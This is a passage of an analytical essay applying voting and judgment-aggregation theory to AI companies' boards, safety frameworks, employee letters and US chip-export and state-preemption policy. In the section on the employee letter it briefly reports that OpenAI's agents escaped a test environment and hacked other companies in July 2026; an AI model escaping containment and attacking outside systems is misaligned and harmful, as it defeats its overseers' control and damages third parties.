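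The country would therefore choose to lead alone when a race was possible and choose restraint when it was not. Nobody with a coherent ranking would do this, because if leading alone is the best of the three outcomes, it is still better than restraint when a race is impossible. In a model of the AI race, the rival's actions determine which outcomes are possible, so a modeller who gave the country its chair's payoffs could predict its usual behaviour correctly and still be wrong about how it would respond when the rival's position changed.

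## The view that a group can reason as one agent, and whether AI companies do

An agenda setter can make a group behave consistently, but the group then pursues her preferences. According to the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, a group can instead hold consistent views of its own, and act on them much as a person would, if its members stop deciding every question by a separate majority vote. Companies look like good candidates for this kind of group agency because they have stated missions, written policies and boards that give reasons for their decisions.

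### Majorities for the reasons but not for the result

Suppose a company's three-person board has agreed to release a new AI model if and only if rivals are close to releasing something similar and the model's safeguards are sufficient. The members judge these two conditions as follows.

| Board member | Are rivals close? | Do the safeguards suffice? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
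| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Most members think rivals are close, and most think the safeguards suffice, yet most oppose the release that these two judgments together require. This can happen because a different majority holds each judgment, and only the first member holds both.

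Pettit named this the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) traces it to legal scholars who noticed a similar problem in courts. Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and two that the defendant broke it, while only one finds both and would hold the defendant liable. Mongin (2018) explains that Pettit's version covers any group that reasons from premises to a conclusion, including political assemblies and expert committees.

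The votes can take place months apart. In one of List and Pettit's examples, a political party promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it must decide whether to cut other spending. Similarly, a board could decide in January that rivals are close and in June that the safeguards are sufficient, then find in September that most members oppose the release.

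### What each procedure gives up

Under a conclusion-based procedure, the board votes only on whether to release the model, and decides against it by two votes to one. This follows the majority's wishes, but the board can't give a reason that most of its members accept. If it told staff that rivals weren't close, or that the safeguards weren't good enough, most members would disagree. The safety team would not know whether it had more work to do.

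Under a premise-based procedure, the board votes only on the two conditions and then applies the agreed rule to decide whether to release the model. It releases the model because a majority accepts each condition, even though most directors oppose the release. A rival who knew only what each director thought about the release would therefore predict the wrong decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* uses the court example to show that the two procedures can give opposite verdicts.

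A premise-based procedure can even produce a decision that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition gets two votes out of three, so under the procedure they must give up the pay rise. A company with three conditions for release could likewise release a model that every director wanted to hold back.

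The procedure also gives members a reason to lie. The second board member thinks rivals are close but wants to stop the release because of the safeguards. If he says rivals are not close, that condition loses two votes to one and the board doesn't release the model.

With a sequential procedure, the board votes on each question in turn unless its earlier decisions have already settled the answer. It never contradicts itself, but its position depends on the order of the questions.

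| Order of questions | First vote | Second vote | What the board must then accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals, safeguards, release | Rivals are close | The safeguards suffice | Release the model |
| Rivals, release, safeguards | Rivals are close | Do not release | The safeguards do not suffice |
| Safeguards, release, rivals | The safeguards suffice | Do not release | Rivals are not close |

In each case, the board accepts one claim that most of its members reject. It might tell a regulator that its safeguards were adequate or inadequate, depending only on who wrote the agenda.

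### Why no even-handed rule always works

List and Pettit proved that other voting rules have the same problem. They considered any rule that turns members' judgments into judgments for the group, and required three things of it:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: nobody's judgments have special weight, so the result stays the same if members swap their opinions.
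- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The group's judgments must also be complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from its other judgments). By the theorem, no rule meets all these requirements if the group has two or more people and the questions include two separate propositions and whether both are true.

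The board example shows why. Two members accept that rivals are close, two accept that the safeguards suffice, and two deny that both are true. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that both conditions hold while denying each of them, which is also contradictory.

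The argument extends to larger boards with an odd number of members. If we add members in pairs, one who accepts both conditions and one who rejects both, the three propositions still have equal support. With an even number, the members can split equally over whether both conditions hold, so an anonymous and systematic rule must accept both answers or neither.

Like Arrow's theorem, this result limits what a group can derive from its members' views, but it applies to judgments instead of rankings. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) compares it with earlier results on preferences and discusses how the two problems are related. In the country with three factions, for example, each majority preference is a judgment that one goal is better than another, and no transitive ranking fits all three judgments.

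Groups that need to be consistent therefore have to give something up. With a premise-based procedure they give up systematicity, since the board treats its conditions differently from its conclusion. With an authority, such as a chief executive whose judgments become the company's, they give up anonymity. List and Pettit think that corporate directors often act as this authority implicitly, and that shareholders can still revolt if the directors do it badly.

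A third way out is for members' views to become more alike. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting is consistent if members can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on everything. The three board members can't form such a line. They could if the third came to think that neither condition held, and the board's views would then be the same as the second member's.

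The board could also accept a proposition only if a large majority supports it. With three questions, requiring more than two thirds prevents contradictions, for the same reason that a large enough majority prevents cycles. But a three-person board would then need unanimity, so in the example it would reach no judgments. List and Pettit warn that a group that needs this much agreement to act would usually be paralysed.

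A group that follows one of these procedures still isn't quite the kind of player used in a race model. List and Pettit consider only yes-or-no judgments and explicitly leave out degrees of confidence. A board might consistently judge its safeguards sufficient without having a single estimate of the chance that they fail, or an agreed view of how much profit would justify that chance.

The procedures also depend on members carrying out decisions they oppose. Under a premise-based procedure, for example, the second and third directors have to accept a release they oppose, and staff have to carry it out even if they oppose it too. Whether AI companies work like this depends partly on who can overrule whom.

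### Who controls the AI companies

Meta comes closest to having a single authority. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, has about three fifths of the votes because his shares carry ten votes each, although he owns a much smaller part of the company. He can therefore choose the directors who supervise him. The single-leader argument fits Meta better than it fits most countries, since no legislature has to approve his budget.

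OpenAI has a less personal structure. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group, the company that develops and sells the AI. The Foundation started with about 26% of the company's shares and Microsoft with about 27%, so the Foundation's control comes from its power over the board, not from its stake. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which makes open conflict between the two boards unlikely.

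A committee of the OpenAI Foundation can stop a model's release on safety grounds. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that, on safety and security questions, the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. This resembles a premise-based procedure because it limits which reasons can count. But directors still must judge whether a release serves the mission, and they could disagree about that as much as about anything else.

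Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. When it sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven co-founders received a special share carrying 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that this vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects the other four. Suppliers such as Amazon and Google own large stakes but have no general vote.

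In 2023, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* described a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first, and later three. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. However, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). It can choose most of the directors who supervise the chief executive, but it can't order him to delay a model.

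If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the votes of the founders' share follow the split among ordinary shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Suppose one founder leaves and the other six divide three against three. If ordinary shareholders favour a proposal by 60% to 40%, the founders' share splits in the same proportion and the proposal passes. The rule guarantees a result, but investors may decide it instead of the founders.

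It also doesn't make the founders' decisions consistent with one another. A different group of four founders can form the majority on each vote, so they could have the same problem as the three-person board.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock market filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the trust resembles a veto player whose veto the founders and employees can remove if they agree to.

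Anthropic's directors also have a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public mission, but the duty includes no rule for combining them. Unlike the three-person board's rule, it doesn't determine a decision once the facts are agreed, so two directors could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about releasing it.

### When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

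Formal control only partly determines what a company does, as OpenAI's board discovered in November 2023. The non-profit board had six members, and investors had no power to remove them. On 17 November, four of the six dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

The board had the authority to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

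A majority of OpenAI's board had the formal power to decide. The effective coalition, meaning the people whose cooperation a decision needed in order to last, also included most of the staff and probably Microsoft. A model that treated the board majority's preferences as OpenAI's would have predicted Sam Altman's dismissal but not his return.

The evidence doesn't support calling the reversal a majority cycle. Such a cycle has to arise within one group, but one group dismissed Altman and a different, much larger group forced his return. Nobody recorded how either group ranked the possible chief executives.

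Even a director who changed sides may have had coherent preferences. Suppose he ranked the outcomes like this:

1. OpenAI replaces Altman and keeps its staff.
2. Altman stays.
3. OpenAI replaces Altman and loses most of its staff.

He would vote for the dismissal if he expected the first outcome, and support Altman's return once the third looked likely. His ranking would stay the same while his information changed.

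OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation gave the Foundation clearer rights over the company's board, including the right to appoint directors, but staff can still leave. Formal control doesn't stop staff from leaving Meta or Anthropic either, although leaders who are popular with their staff may never face that threat.

### Whether safety frameworks bind the companies that write them

A safety framework is a company's published policy for deciding which AI capabilities are dangerous and what the company must do before developing or releasing a model that has them. The framework could work as a premise-based procedure. The company would settle its standards in advance, test each model against them, and accept the result even if most of its executives wanted something else.

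OpenAI's framework partly fits this description. An internal group of experts assesses each model and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, with oversight from the board's safety committee. The experts' findings are therefore closer to the advice a president receives than to premises that leaders have to accept.

In April 2025, OpenAI also made the framework's standards less fixed by adding a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before adjusting them, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI said it would still keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

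The clause lets competition count in both premises, as a reason to release the model and as a reason to require less of its safeguards. On the three-person board, the second member opposes the release only because she thinks the safeguards fall short. If a rival's careless release lowers the standard enough for her to accept them, she answers yes to both questions, and the board releases the model with two votes in favour.

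One argument for the clause is that rivals might not believe an unconditional promise to hold back even if another company released something just as dangerous, and a promise with stated exceptions may be easier to keep. Another is that OpenAI must announce any adjustment, which gives outsiders a chance to object. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and it can revise the framework again.

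The same revision removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks and left it to other policies. So a company can change what its framework requires by changing the list of questions, even if its answers stay the same. Later in 2025, California passed a law that required large AI developers to follow their published frameworks and explain important changes, but still allowed them to make those changes.

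Frameworks are therefore better evidence of what a company will do next month than of what it will do when following the framework would seriously hurt it. A modeller could treat them as rules that are hard to change, like the committee rules that Riker thought were only somewhat more durable than policies. A company that changes its framework faces embarrassment, legal risk and the anger of employees who joined because of the old promise.

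### What the "Pacing the Frontier" letter reveals

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the aim as being able to slow down if necessary.

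akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from the first day, counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The letter was not a revolt against management. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. OpenAI also supported the idea as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

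The disagreement appears in the comments that 70 of the signatories added. At Anthropic, Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while Luke Bennett wrote that there was nothing to lose from slowing down collectively. Grace Atwood, also at Anthropic, wanted companies to move effort into safety research without slowing research overall. At OpenAI, David Clyde feared every path he could see that lacked a near-term negotiated slowdown. His colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

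These people could all sign because the letter covered only what they agreed on. In List and Pettit's terms, they gave up completeness by accepting that the world needs the tools but leaving open when anyone should use them. Their agreement may also be partly spurious in Mongin's sense. Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he thought a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good, which is a very different reason from Clyde's.

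The comments are weak evidence about whole companies. Only 6% of the signatories wrote one, people who opposed the letter had no reason to write, and nobody ranked a set of options. The comments show that people in the same company disagree about the danger and about what to do, but they can't show that majorities in any company would cycle.

A company can be coherent even if its leaders sign such a letter and then keep racing. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company must automate AI research or lose to its rivals, and that it won't slow down on its own. A company would behave this way if it preferred a shared slowdown to a race, and a race to slowing down alone. That ranking is transitive, and it is typical of a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate only if the others do.

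Companies sometimes stop alone, at least briefly. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked other companies in July 2026, OpenAI paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a modeller shouldn't assume that slowing down alone is always the worst outcome for a company, regardless of recent events.

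TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes another letter from 2026, which set staff more directly against their employers. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to take over an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI's executives and many of its researchers may therefore want different things on military contracts.

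### When a model can treat a company as one player

Meta is the AI company that a modeller can most safely treat as one player. Zuckerberg's preferences are a reasonable stand-in for the company's on decisions such as how much to spend on data centres or whether to publish a model's weights. They are less useful for predicting how many researchers would stay if he chose something that most of them hated.

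OpenAI and Anthropic can also be treated as single players in models of ordinary competitive decisions, such as how fast to release the next AI system when rivals are close. Their executives make these decisions, and the boards and staff have mostly gone along with them. The modeller should still infer each company's payoffs from what it has done in similar situations, because its mission statement is too vague to determine them.

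The assumption is much weaker for decisions that would set these groups against one another. If OpenAI's board wanted to replace its chief executive again, a model would need to include at least the board, the staff and the main suppliers of money and computing power as separate players. If Anthropic could pursue its mission only by taking a very large loss, the founders, the directors chosen by the trust and the employees might want different things.

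A long pause in development belongs in this second group, even if every chief executive supports it. The executives could sign an agreement, but employees and investors would bear much of the loss, and researchers could leave for a company that had not signed. A model of whether the companies would keep such an agreement should include those people, because the companies can't keep it without their cooperation.

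## Whether US policy on AI competition shows cycling

Since 2022, the US government has restricted sales of AI chips to China, relaxed some of the restrictions and then tightened others. Federal politicians have also tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. Majority cycles could produce changes like these, but so could more ordinary causes. A modeller needs to know which cause produced them, because each implies something different about what the country will do next.

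### What would count as a cycle

A preference cycle needs at least three options. If a government bans a chip, allows it and then bans it again, either something other than the policy changed or the choice also included a third option, such as allowing sales for a fee.

Four explanations of a reversal make different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Majority cycle | A different majority of the same group supports each step, and policy can return to its starting point although nobody has changed their mind |
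| New agenda setter | The reversal follows a change in who writes or blocks proposals, and the new policy lasts as long as that person's power does |
| New information | People who supported the old policy change their minds soon after they learn something |
| Lobbying or bargaining | Somebody gives the government something in return, and the policy may lapse if they stop |

More than one explanation can be true of the same decision, and reversals alone do not show a cycle. Proving a cycle would require evidence that, at one time and with the same three or more options available, majorities of the same group preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. As with the Wilmot Proviso, the record usually shows which option won but not how people ranked the others.

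### Chip exports from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules on chip exports. In October 2022, under President Biden, it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then made versions for China that stayed just within the limits. It cut the speed of the connection between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

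BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by also counting a chip's total processing performance. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the aim was to keep China from getting technology that would modernise its military and threaten the United States and its allies. Nvidia responded with another modified chip, the H20. In 2024, BIS restricted the high-speed memory that AI chips use and added 140 Chinese entities to its trade blacklist. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip sales to most of the world so that China couldn't get computing power through other countries.

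President Trump's second administration both tightened and loosened controls on chip exports. In spring 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. In May it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In August it approved H20 sales to China on condition that the US government received 15% of the proceeds.

That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a more powerful chip, with the government taking 25%. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to judge each application separately. Applicants had to show, among other things, that the sales would not reduce supplies for American customers. The government no longer justified its policy only on military grounds. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary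 Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. These figures come from a House committee report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But in July, Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200 had been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

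The latest major rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. But it formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, so it tightened some controls while removing others.

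The new rule left the H200 policy in place. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were necessary. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China. The company gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting imports, and about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Someone who looked only at shipments could therefore mistake the effect of Chinese import restrictions for a change in US policy.

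It is even debatable whether the overall policy has reversed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a clear trend since 2022 towards tighter controls, though "in fits and starts". That fairly describes the number of restricted products and routes, but it fits the H200 chip less well. The H200 was almost impossible to export legally to China in 2025, and a year later Chinese companies could buy it with a licence.

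### Why chip policy changed

New information explains the changes under Biden fairly well. Officials kept the same goal and extended the rules when they saw how companies were getting around them. They did not return to an earlier policy.

The US dropped the Diffusion Rule after a new president took office, as we would expect if a change of agenda setter changes policy. But Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from industry and US allies that began before the change of president. Lobbying may have influenced what the new administration wanted, though the administration could act only after taking office.

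The H20 is the best candidate for a cycle because the same administration blocked the chip and then approved it within months. Nvidia could at first sell the chip freely, then could not sell it, and then could sell it for a fee, so the approval did not fully restore the old policy. Suppose three equally powerful groups in Washington ranked these options as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
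|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials | Ban | Free sale | Sale for a fee |
| Allies of the chip companies | Free sale | Sale for a fee | Ban |
| Officials who want revenue | Sale for a fee | Ban | Free sale |

Majorities would then prefer a ban to free sale, sale for a fee to a ban, and free sale to sale for a fee. Like the security officials in this example, some people think that charging for such sales makes them worse. The Congressional Research Service reports that former officials objected to trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions.

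Actual US policy took the first two steps of this cycle but not the third. The government has not gone back to free sale, and it increased its share from 15% to 25% for the H200. There could still be a cycle, because whoever controlled the agenda could have prevented the last step. But the rankings in the table are invented, and nobody has published evidence of what the real ones were.

In July 2025, BIS dropped its licence requirement for chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies, which is direct evidence of bargaining. BIS also reportedly held back other controls during tariff talks. The H20 approval came the following month, so it was probably part of the same negotiations, although the payment to the government suggests that revenue mattered too.

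The Affiliates Rule fits the bargaining explanation even better. In September 2025, BIS applied its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates too, and in November it suspended this change for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reported that on the day BIS announced this, China extended the suspension of some of its own trade measures by two months. Officials from the two countries had held a video call three days earlier.

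This explanation can be tested soon. If China ends its suspensions in January and the United States then enforces the Affiliates Rule, bargaining will look like the right explanation. If the United States keeps its suspension whatever China does, the rule's opponents in Washington probably matter more than bargaining.

The H200 decision followed a summit with President Xi and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Huang argued that China would develop fewer chips of its own if it could buy slightly older American ones. Such lobbying is hard to separate from new information, because a lobbyist may change an official's mind with a good argument. If officials kept the policy after the lobbyist lost his influence, that would suggest he had persuaded them. Huang resigned in November 2026 and Bessent defended the existing restrictions about a week later, which is slight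 evidence of persuasion. But the agreement with China still existed, which gave the administration another reason to leave the policy alone.

The November rule followed a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that gives Chinese firms remote access to advanced chips. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China, and Huang resigned amid allegations of an affair with one of its executives. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) links the rule to fears that the resignation had heightened. New information therefore seems the obvious explanation for the rule.

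However, the officials who made the decision had known about the problem for months. *Scoop*, an Axios article (Caputo and Curi, 2026), reports that a classified memo warned the president and others in May about Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed employee whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick delayed it each time. At the November meeting, Bessent, the secretaries of defence and state, and the US trade representative all wanted the controls. Only Lutnick objected, warning of a trade war with China.

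If this account is right, the delay came from one person whose department had to write the rule, much like the subordinate in Jo's model whom a boss finds hard to overrule. The officials were almost unanimous, so a cycle did not cause it. The account relies on six anonymous sources, and a Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. But the press release from BIS (2026) supports part of the account, describing the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and issued at their direction. The scandal probably made further delay too embarrassing, and the president's other advisers then took over the drafting.

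The president and his officials made these changes without a vote, so a majority cycle could have arisen only among a handful of advisers, or indirectly through the voters and legislators they wanted to please. A bill in Congress, H.R. 6875, would generally prohibit licences for certain chips unless Congress approved each one by joint resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Majorities would then matter much more, but the policy could still be stable because exports would remain banned whenever Congress failed to agree.

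### The dispute over state AI laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters often justified this by citing rivalry with China. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote a lobbyist who argued that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country down, as well as advertisements that warned against letting China get the upper hand.

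On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the bill. The vote is a poor guide to what senators wanted. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it, but he had little to gain by voting for his own proposal once defeat was certain. Shortly before, he had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, who then abandoned the compromise and proposed the removal. Senators had therefore discussed at least three options: ten years, five years and no moratorium. The roll call does not show how they ranked them.

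Republican leaders in the House then considered adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill in late 2025, but left it out. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws they judged too burdensome. The order was weaker than the measure the House had passed, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

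The idea returned to Congress in 2026 as part of larger proposals. In October, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill among legislators. The bill combined federal rules for evaluating powerful models with a clause that would override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the clause was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

This series contains less reversal than it seems to. The Senate rejected a moratorium and has not since voted for one. The president favoured overriding state laws and used his own powers when Congress would not act. A change of agenda setter explains the move from Congress to the White House, if the term covers passing an issue to someone who doesn't need a majority. Lobbying probably kept the proposal under consideration, but it doesn't explain the timing, because the industry had also lobbied before the Senate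 vote. The supporters' main argument, that China would overtake a country with fifty sets of rules, did not depend on anything they had learned since July.

Even if the Senate passed a bill like Anthropic's, that would not show a cycle. The vote on the 2025 moratorium was mostly a choice between state rules and no rules. A senator could consistently reject the moratorium and later accept federal rules in place of state ones, because federal rules are a different option from no rules.

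### Whether opinion lies on one line

Majority preferences can't cycle if everyone's preferences are single-peaked on a line from slow to fast. Polls from 2026 are consistent with such preferences but don't establish them. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast". In a September Quinnipiac poll, included in an Our World in Data comparison of surveys, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

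If pace were the only issue and people's preferences were single-peaked, the AP-NORC result would imply that at least 64% of adults prefer a slightly slower pace to the present one, and that this majority is not part of any cycle. Federal policy that still favoured speed would then show that the government disagreed with the public, not that the public's preferences were incoherent.

But neither question mentions China. Someone who thinks the pace is too fast may want both countries to slow down but still prefer a race to slowing down alone. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, came closer to posing a trade-off. In that survey, 80% of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. However,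 respondents were weighing safety against speed, not against a lead over China. They might be willing to wait longer for better AI but not to let a rival have it first.

The evidence for a second dimension is better among officials. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned AI, and he wanted the controls that Lutnick delayed. Huang also wanted rapid progress, but with more sales to China. Hegseth and Huang would be close together on a scale of views about pace and far apart on one about exports. Rivalry with China doesn't divide politicians neatly either. Cruz used it to argue for light regulation, while the Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, warned just as strongly about falling behind but voted against the moratorium.

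The main proposals of late 2026 combine even more issues. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

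Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a stricter bill in September, according to the magazine *Reason*. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, opposed Amodei's plan from the other direction, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself.

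These positions can be ordered by pace, with the ban at one end, no new limits at the other and Amodei's plan in between. If everyone judged them only by pace, few people would rank Amodei's plan last. But Sacks's objection is about who benefits from a law, and supporters of a ban could share it. Some of them might rank Amodei's plan below no law at all, because they think it would protect the largest companies and reduce pressure for stronger limits.

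A small group of such people could be enough to create a cycle. Suppose that a population has these first choices:

- 40% want no new limits, with Amodei's plan second and the ban last.
- 25% want Amodei's plan, with the ban second and no new limits last.
- 35% want the ban, but disagree about their second choice.

If all the supporters of the ban put Amodei's plan second, it beats no new limits by 60% to 40% and the ban by 65% to 35%, so it is the Condorcet winner. But if three in ten of them preferred no new limits to Amodei's plan, no new limits would beat his plan by 50.5% to 49.5%. Amodei's plan would still beat the ban, and the ban would beat no new limits by 60% to 40%, completing a cycle. Nobody has published such rankings, but pollsters could easily ask supporters of a ban what they would choose if they couldn't have one.

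The packages also make votes harder to interpret. A legislator might like Amodei's testing rules but dislike the waiting period, or support a ban on superintelligence but not a new department. In November, Casar made a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. If the narrower ban passed after the broader bill had failed, the more likely explanation would be that legislators disliked something in the broader bill, though majorities could also have been inconsistent.

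### China's internal disagreements

Models of the race usually represent China as even more unified than the United States. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that this overlooks local governments and companies. Authority is more centralised in China, but local governments try out AI policies, and technology companies both help regulate the technology and help shape policy in their own interest. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann described a process in which local officials develop their own policies and national leaders decide which ones to spread.

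National leaders can spread only the experiments that somebody has tried, so they resemble a president who depends on her advisers for options. If several leaders share the final decision, their collective preferences could also cycle.

Chinese chip policy shows a conflict between companies' need for more computing power and the government's desire for the country to depend less on American technology. In January 2026, officials reportedly told some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to eNCA's *US allows Nvidia to send advanced AI chips to China with restrictions*. They had also considered making companies buy a certain proportion of Chinese chips. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, but Beijing was still withholding approval for large-scale imports.

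A leadership with coherent preferences could have done all this. It might have wanted just enough foreign chips to keep its companies competitive while leaving room for Chinese manufacturers. A compromise between ministries, or an attempt to get better terms from Washington, could have led to the same actions. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because it consists mainly of anonymous reports about what officials told companies. China has no contested roll calls like the Senate's, and its state-run newspapers report the positions the government wants to present. A modeller who treats China as a single player is relying largely on the lack of evidence about disagreement.

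### What data would settle the question

The most useful evidence for the United States would be private rankings from the people who make or approve policy. Researchers could ask members of Congress or their senior staff to rank the same three or four options at the same time. On chips, the options might be a ban on the H200, sale for a fee, and unrestricted sale. On rivalry, they might be the United States leading alone, both countries racing, and both holding back. Researchers would have to describe each option precisely, because two people who support "restraint" may be imagining different treaties.

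Even incomplete rankings could rule out a cycle, because answers to two questions can be enough. A person with transitive preferences can agree with at most two of the three comparisons that make up a cycle, so the shares of people who agree with each comparison can't add up to more than 200%. If 80% of legislators prefer a ban to free sale, and 75% prefer sale for a fee to a ban, then at most 45% can prefer free sale to sale for a fee, which is too few for a cycle in that direction. A cycle in the other direction is also impossible, because it would require a majority to prefer free sale to a ban.

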